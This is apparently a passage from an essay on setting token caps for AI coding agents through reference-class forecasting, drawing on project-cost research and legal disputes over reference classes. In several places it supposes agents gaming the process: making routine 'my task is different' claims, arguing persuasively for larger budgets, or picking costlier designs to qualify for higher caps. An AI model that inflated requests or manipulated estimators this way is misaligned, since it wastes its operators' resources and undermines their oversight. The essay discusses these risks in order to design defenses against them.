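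Heavy tails are a further reason to use logarithms. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that the overruns of 5,392 IT projects follow a power law. If agents' costs did too, with an exponent α of 2 or less, their standard deviation would be infinite, and *r* and *b* would shift with every enormous run. The logarithm of a power-law cost has a finite standard deviation, 1/α, so the slope stabilizes as data accumulate. A bell curve fitted to the logarithms would still understate the most extreme costs.

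### The record of past claims

Agents' claims that their tasks are different form a reference class of their own. The log can store each claim when the agent makes it, along with the agent's reason and the class the estimator had proposed. Afterward, the estimator can check whether the run was unusual for that class.

Suppose a company has logged 50 cases, across all its kinds of work, in which an agent claimed that its task would be unusually expensive. If the claims carried no information, about 5 of those runs would have cost more than the 90th percentile of the proposed class. In this invented example, 20 did. A claim therefore raises the chance of such a cost from 10% to 40%, though with only 50 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The claims are well worth considering, but 30 of the 50 runs stayed within the 90th percentile, which the agent had implied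 would be too low.

A cap at the class's 90th percentile would cover only 60% of runs in which the agent says its task is different. To cover 90% of them, the estimator can divide each such run's token count by the 90th percentile of its class and sort the 50 ratios from smallest to largest. Under the coverage rule used earlier for small classes, the 46th ratio is the multiplier for the cap. If that ratio is 1.5, the payments task, whose class has a 90th percentile of 3.0 million tokens, would get a cap of 4.5 million.

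But the estimator should check for overlap before adding this adjustment to the regression. Agents probably claim that their task is different mostly when their estimates are high, and the regression already uses those estimates. To find out whether the claim adds information, the estimator has to compare runs with similar estimates, some with a claim and some without.

The record can also mislead if claims affect budgets. An agent given a larger budget may use more because it has more. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, mostly kept working until close to the time it had been told to take. Some of the 20 expensive runs might therefore have been cheaper under a smaller budget. If the company instead rejects a claim and caps the run at the 90th percentile, the run cannot exceed the cap, so the claim will look false in the log even if it was true.

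A company can separate these effects by experiment. It would enforce the same high cap on every run in which the agent says its task is different, but tell only a random half of those agents about the cap and give the rest the ordinary figure. If the two halves' runs cost the same, the stated budget did not cause the high costs. Agents given the ordinary figure might give up early, so the company would also have to compare how many tasks each half completed.

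Bai, Lin, Ouyang, Garikaparthi, Ofengenden and their colleagues asked agents for figures, but not for reasons why a task falls outside its reference class. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether an agent's reason adds any information to its figure.

A good record may also not last. If agents learn that claims bring larger budgets, they have a reason to make more of them. Adding 150 uninformative claims would add about 15 expensive runs, lowering the share of claims followed by an unusual cost from 40% to 17.5%. Counting claims separately for each reason given would help an estimator notice which reasons had become routine.

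### Paying for a first stage

When a task has no useful precedent, a small first stage can provide evidence that the record lacks. Suppose a task is worth 6.0 million tokens to a company and has a 60% chance of needing 3.0 million tokens and a 40% chance of needing 12.0 million. Committing to finish it loses 0.6 million tokens on average, because the expected use is 6.6 million. With a cap of 3.0 million, the company gains 0.6 million on average, since it finishes the task if 3.0 million is enough and loses only that amount if it isn't.

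Now suppose that the first 0.5 million tokens of work would reveal which version it is. The company can stop there if the task is expensive, and its average gain is

0.6 × (6.0 − 3.0) − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.6 million tokens.

The gain depends on whether the first stage tests what might make the task expensive. Translating files would have been a poor first stage for Bun, because the trouble came later. For the payments task, a good first stage might be to convert the dates in copies of a few old records and run the program's tests on them. Working on copies also lets the company stop without leaving the real data half converted.

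After the stage, the estimator should base the new forecast on what the stage revealed, not just ask the agent how much is left. The models that Lin and colleagues tested still guessed too low when they could see their usage so far. What the stage has cost should also not affect the decision to continue. Flyvbjerg lists escalation of commitment, the habit of justifying further spending by what one has already spent, among the ten most important biases in project management.

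The estimator still needs a figure for the size of the first stage and a provisional total, and can get both by dividing the task into parts that have precedents. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a bank that did this with large IT programmes its teams had thought unique. People who had moved live systems before could say how long that part would take, even if nobody had run the whole programme. But adding up the parts leaves out problems that arise between them, such as the Bun agents overwriting each other's changes.

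Another way is to take a minimum from a class whose cost risk the new task should exceed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tell of a Swedish official who had to decide how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling its reactors. Flyvbjerg at first refused the official's request for help for lack of data, since hardly anyone had dismantled a reactor under normal conditions. But the official had noticed that his consultants gave the work a lower cost risk than Flyvbjerg had found for roads and railways, which people have built for generations. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum, basing the first payments on them and adjusting the payments as countries learned more, and Sweden adopted the approach.

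An estimator could likewise use the costs of the twelve data-altering runs as a minimum for a conversion that is clearly harder than any of them. But this relies on judging that the new task is harder in every way that affects cost. With Bun, an estimator might have reasoned that a port of half a million lines would take at least as long as earlier rewrites of that size, and that minimum would have been far too high. An estimator should therefore use a minimum from another class only to set the provisional total, and should keep the first payment small enough to lose.

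## Who should choose the reference class

Whoever chooses the reference class largely determines the token cap. An agent can argue for a large budget for the payments task by citing the twelve runs that altered stored data. Someone who wants to save tokens can cite the fifteen earlier runs on the payments program, which averaged 0.9 million. If both classes have the same proportional spread as the full record, their 80th percentiles are about 4.1 and 1.3 million tokens.

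Someone who sees the figures before choosing a class has even more room to influence the estimate. Each yes-or-no feature in the log doubles the number of classes a task belongs to, because the chooser can match on the feature or ignore it. Five features give 32 classes and ten give 1,024. Many of these classes contain only a few runs, and the average of five runs typically differs from the true average by about half a million tokens. Someone who looks through enough small classes will find one whose average is near the figure they want.

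Lawyers also play reference class tennis. Cheng (2009) warns in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that a lawyer who manipulates the class enough "can arrive at any background risk number he wants". Cheng doesn't expect juries to catch this. They would laugh at a class of women who own blue handbags and like sushi, so each side offers a sensible-looking class that favours its case.

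Here is what five different choosers might do with the payments task.

| Who chooses | What they might use | Cap (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| The requesting agent | The 12 data-altering runs | 4.1 |
| An independent estimator | The same 12 runs, pooled with the full record | 2.9 or 3.6 |
| A rule fixed before the request | All 200 code changes | 2.2 |
| Two sides arguing before a decider | The 12 data-altering runs or the 15 payments-program runs | 4.1 or 1.3 |
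| The person who pays | Halfway between the request and the median run | 2.6 |

### The agent and the payer

The requesting agent has already read the code, so it can choose a class with almost no extra work. It may be the only one to notice that the program's existing records need converting. But once its task is approved, it has a motive to ask for more.

In this case the agent's choice is a good one, since altering stored data does raise costs. But an agent that was only trying to get more tokens would make the same choice, so one request isn't enough to tell which kind of agent made it. A hundred requests might be, because an agent choosing on relevance would sometimes propose a class that lowers its own cap.

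The person who pays has the best claim to decide, because they bear the cost and know what a finished change is worth, but they are less able to estimate what it will cost. If the agent requests 4.0 million tokens and the median run used 1.2 million, the payer may split the difference at 2.6 million, which no group of past runs supports. The payer's time is also expensive compared with a run. The leaderboard runs that Kapoor and colleagues published cost $1.84 on average, about the same as one minute of an engineer's time at $110 an hour.

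It makes more sense for the payer to decide how much risk of a stopped run to accept, which is a question about value, and for someone else to choose the reference class.

### An independent estimator

The investor in the A-Train, the planned railway described earlier, did roughly this by hiring Flyvbjerg to check the sponsors' forecast. In his eight-step procedure, the checker sets the benchmark in step two and examines the forecaster's record in step four, but asks for the forecaster's comments only in step seven. By then the checker has fixed the class, so a forecaster who argues that the project is different has to argue against a benchmark that is already set. This order also helps when forecasters are honest, because their reasons might otherwise influence the checker's choice of class.

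According to *NPRA's Cost Estimation Method Assessment*, Norway's public roads administration estimates the cost of a road, and independent assessors must review the project at the concept stage and again before parliament decides. This requirement then applied to every major public investment above 750 million kroner, so Norway paid for outside review only where an error would be expensive.

Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, found that overruns on Norwegian roads fell and that the outside consultants' estimates were more accurate than the authorities' own. But the authorities had also begun to overestimate costs systematically. A likely reason is that an authority gains by asking for more money if it expects trouble for overruns but little for coming in under budget.

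*Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) covers 96 Norwegian government projects and reports that better estimating methods combined with outside review can significantly reduce overruns. Because the methods and the review were introduced together, nobody can tell how much outside review would have helped by itself. The reviewers also assessed whole estimates, so the results are only indirect evidence about who should choose a reference class.

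A 2009 law created the Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which produces or approves independent cost estimates for major weapons programmes. The office reports to the defence secretary, so the military service that wants the weapon does not control the estimate.

Separation removes the requester's motive but leaves the estimator a good deal of discretion. In the payments example, the estimator could defend either pooled cap, 2.9 or 3.6 million tokens, even if nobody lobbied for one. Estimators also have their own incentives. An estimator who is blamed for every stopped run but never for waste will come to prefer classes whose tasks used more tokens.

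An estimator with judgement is better than a rule at noticing when no reference class fits. The estimator can then pay for a small first stage instead of forcing the task into the nearest class.

### Categories fixed in advance

British transport planners mostly don't choose their own reference class. The Department for Transport's 2024 guidance sorts projects into seven categories: rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, IT, land and property, and rolling stock. If a project mixes several, the promoter divides it into parts and applies each category's uplift to its own part. The department tells promoters whose projects fit none of the categories to contact it about a class made for that type of project.

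The guidance allows a promoter with enough evidence to use a different uplift, for instance if a large database of similar schemes and independent experts support the risk assessment. It suggests that a higher uplift may be appropriate for a particularly novel scheme, so a promoter who wants a low cost estimate gains nothing by calling the project unique. The department makes the final decision on the uplift, in consultation with the promoter.

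An agent asking for tokens has the opposite incentive. It would benefit from a higher estimate, so copying the British rule on novelty would reward agents for calling their tasks new.

Fixed categories are easy to apply and audit. Whoever writes them still has power over the estimates, but uses it before knowing which requests will benefit. People may then argue about which category a cost belongs in. At the earliest stage the uplift is 56% for rail and 70% for buildings, so a promoter who moves £10 million of cost from a station building to its track lowers the total by £1.4 million. The guidance lists stations under buildings, which settles part of that argument.

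The rule also depends on accurate figures, and a bad figure affects the estimate for every project in the category until someone replaces it. The department's uplift for IT projects at the earliest stage used to be 200%. Newer data put it at 69%, and De Reyck and colleagues suspected that the old figure might never have been accurate. This revision alone would have reduced the estimate for an IT project with a base cost of £50 million from £150 million to £84.5 million.

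Differences in project size also cause problems. About 90% of the Network Rail projects in an earlier study cost less than £7 million, while the main rail uplifts are based mostly on large new lines. Under the guidance, cheaper rail projects therefore use a separate set of figures.

For the payments task, a rule whose only category is "code change" gives an estimate of 2.2 million tokens. A rule with a category for changes to stored data gives 4.1 million, if it accepts a class of twelve runs.

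### Two sides and a decider

Courts have long had to choose between figures offered by interested parties. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), Cheng observes that nobody knows how to find the best reference class for a case, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better. Statisticians' methods for comparing models can do that.

He treats a reference class as a simple statistical model, so choosing between a broad class and a narrow one becomes a choice between a simpler model and a more complex one. One well-known method, Akaike's information criterion, charges a model for each extra quantity it estimates. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a proposal's score is

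*n* ln(*S*/*n*) + 2*k*,

and the lower score wins. Here *n* is the number of past runs and *k* is the number of class averages in the proposal. *S* is the total of the squared errors when each run's forecast is the average of its class.

Say the payments agent proposes separating the data-altering runs from the rest, and a second agent, rewarded for saving tokens, proposes separating the runs on the payments program. If token use has a standard deviation of 1.0 million both among the data-altering runs and among the others, the first split improves on a single class of 200 by 18.5 points and the second by 3.3. The requesting agent wins, and the cap is 4.1 million. A split into the seven days of the week would have to cut the squared errors by about 6% just to pay for its six extra averages. (Token costs are skewed, so a real comparison should use their logarithms.)

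But the decider can miss a better forecast when neither the agent arguing for a high cap nor the one arguing for a low cap has a reason to mention it. Adding about 1.3 million tokens for altering data and subtracting about 0.6 million for working on the payments program improves the score by 20.9 points, more than either proposal does. This forecast predicts an average of 2.2 million tokens and gives a cap of about 3.3 million.

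That forecast assumes the two effects add up, and no past run had both features. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, a reply to Cheng, considers this situation. He proposes finding the features that correlate with the outcome and using the class of cases that share all of them. If that class is empty and the wider ones conflict, he regards the problem as unsolved. In his example, 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and a man is both a Texan and a philosopher. A court may then have to hear arguments about which feature matters more, with no formula to settle it.

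Franklin also thinks that other statistical methods are as credible as Akaike's. If the sides can choose the formula as well as the class, they will argue about both. A company can avoid this by naming one test in advance, such as how accurately each class forecasts the cost of runs the company has held back.

Cheng and Franklin both discuss the case of Charles Shonubi. Customs officers stopped him at New York's JFK airport in December 1991, and over two days he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips, and federal sentencing rules tied his punishment to the total he had carried. The facts that follow are from Newman's (1997) appeal ruling in *United States v. Shonubi*.

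The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight. The result, about 3.4 kilograms, raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and he imposed 151. The appeal court rejected the multiplication. Weinstein then held a long hearing with an expert for each side and two appointed by the court. The government's expert used records of 117 other Nigerian couriers caught at JFK in the same period, who had carried 432.1 grams on average. He used random draws of seven couriers to calculate a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2.7 kilograms in total on his earlier trips.

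The court's experts questioned whether every trip was alike. One of them put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, considered what it would be like to swallow them, and concluded that couriers learn to carry more over time. Weinstein settled on a total of one to three kilograms. The sentence, which included an increase for perjury, was again 151 months.

The appeal court threw out the sentence a second time. It required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had carried, such as his drug records or admissions, and the data came from 117 other couriers. It ordered a sentence based on the final trip alone. A later ruling in *United States v. Shonubi* put the bottom of the new range, including the increase for perjury, at 97 months.

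Franklin asks why the court should have compared Shonubi with Nigerian couriers and not with toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since collecting tolls there was his day job. He answers that being a courier is relevant to the amount smuggled and being a toll collector isn't. The appeal was decided on a different objection, that a man should not be punished for uncharged conduct based on what others had done. Setting a token cap doesn't punish anyone, so a company has much less reason to refuse evidence from other runs. The class of couriers was also biased if those carrying more were more likely to be caught. A log of completed runs has a similar problem because it leaves out the runs that failed.

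The case also shows how much work a dispute over the reference class can take. Weinstein's second opinion ran to 177 typed pages, and the appeals court still rejected it. Two models could argue over a token budget for far less money, but even that is wasteful for a run worth a dollar or two.

### When the estimator is also a model

A company may well use an AI model as the independent estimator. If it is the same model the requesting agent runs on, or a closely related one, the two may make the same mistakes even though the estimator has nothing to gain from the budget.

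Suppose each forecast has a typical error of σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the two forecasts then has a typical error of

σ√((1 + ρ)/2).

Averaging two estimates removes 29% of the error if their errors are unrelated, but only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If both models also tend to guess too low, averaging doesn't correct that bias. So when the payments agent asks for 4.0 million tokens and its twin estimates 3.8 million, their agreement is weak support for the request.

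A different company's model may make similar errors, since all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested mostly forecast too few tokens. An estimator that calculates from the run logs has a better chance of making different errors. A company can check this by recording both forecasts for each task and correlating their errors.

A decider who reads the agent's case can also be persuaded by an argument that is wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. The experiments were not about budgets, and they tested people, so a model acting as decider might respond differently. Still, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks has an incentive to write whatever gets it more tokens, even if nobody intended this. The decider can reduce the effect by choosing the class from a list of checked facts before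 seeing the amount requested or the agent's argument. This is harder with a really new task, because the agent's explanation may be the only evidence.

With AI, the figures for fixed categories can go out of date quickly. Britain replaced its 2004 uplifts after about sixteen years, but a company may change its model or harness several times in one year, and each change can alter what the same task costs. The figures for each category therefore need an expiry date, or at least a check whenever the set-up changes.

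### A rule with exceptions

These choosers have different weaknesses, so a company could combine them. The payer would set the acceptable risk in advance, and a written rule would assign each task to a class using facts known before the run. The requesting agent could name features that move its task to another class, but only features that someone can check and that affected cost in past runs. If no class fits, a separate decider would choose one or pay for a first stage.

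Under this arrangement, the payments task starts among the 200 code changes, with a cap of 2.2 million tokens. The estimator ignores the agent's remark that the task is unusual, but takes into account its statement that the task alters stored data once a program has confirmed that the existing records hold dates in the old form. The estimator then applies the pooling formula the rule prescribes. If that formula is the one that gave the narrow class more weight, the cap is 3.6 million.

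After each run, the company would score the choice of reference class. It also needs to keep the forecasts from the rejected classes for comparison. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* explains that this works over many tasks, though it can't for one, because the cases where two forecasters disagree can show that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the decider's forecast was at least 1.0 million tokens above the default on each of 40 tasks. At least one of the two average forecasts must then be off by half a million tokens or more. If token use has a standard deviation of 1.0 million, 40 runs locate the true average to within about 0.3 million, which is precise enough to show that at least one forecaster is wrong.

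What the score rewards also matters. *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* recommends judging estimators on calibration, meaning that outcomes fall within the estimated limits as often as promised, and on how informative their estimates are. In 69 large Norwegian government projects, the estimates meant to have an even chance of being exceeded were quite accurate and unbiased, and the ranges were reasonably well calibrated. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. A decider who gave every code change 3.0 million tokens would keep about 90% of runs within the cap without distinguishing a data conversion from a spelling correction. If the score counted only overruns, deciders would have the same reason as the Norwegian road authorities to ask for too much.

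Agents might adapt to the rule. If altering stored data brings a larger budget, an agent gains by choosing a design that alters it, even when a simpler design would work. The company can limit this by relying on features of the request, which a person wrote, rather than features of the agent's plan. It can't always do so, because some of the most important facts appear only in the code.

Another objection is that scoring is too slow. Suppose the decider aims to keep 80% of exceptional runs within their caps. After 25 exceptions, a decider who truly meets that target could still score anywhere from about 64% to 96% by chance. After 100, the range is still 72% to 88%, and the company may have replaced the model that produced those runs. A small company might never learn whether its decider is any good, and would do better to keep the rule simple and allow few exceptions.

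It could also become unclear who is responsible for a bad cap, since the payer, the rule-writer, the agent and the decider could each blame the others. Recording in the log who chose the class, and on what evidence, would help and take little effort.

No one seems to have published a test of the whole arrangement, for agents or for construction projects. Britain has tried the fixed categories with a department that rules on exceptions, and Norway has tried the outside check. A company could start by replaying old requests. Each chooser would pick a class without seeing the outcome, and the company would compare the resulting caps with what the runs used. This would measure accuracy cheaply, but the company would learn little about advocacy, because the agents that wrote the old requests didn't know that their choice of class would affect their budgets. To study advocacy, the company would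 have to tell agents how their budgets would be set, then assign live requests to different choosers at random.
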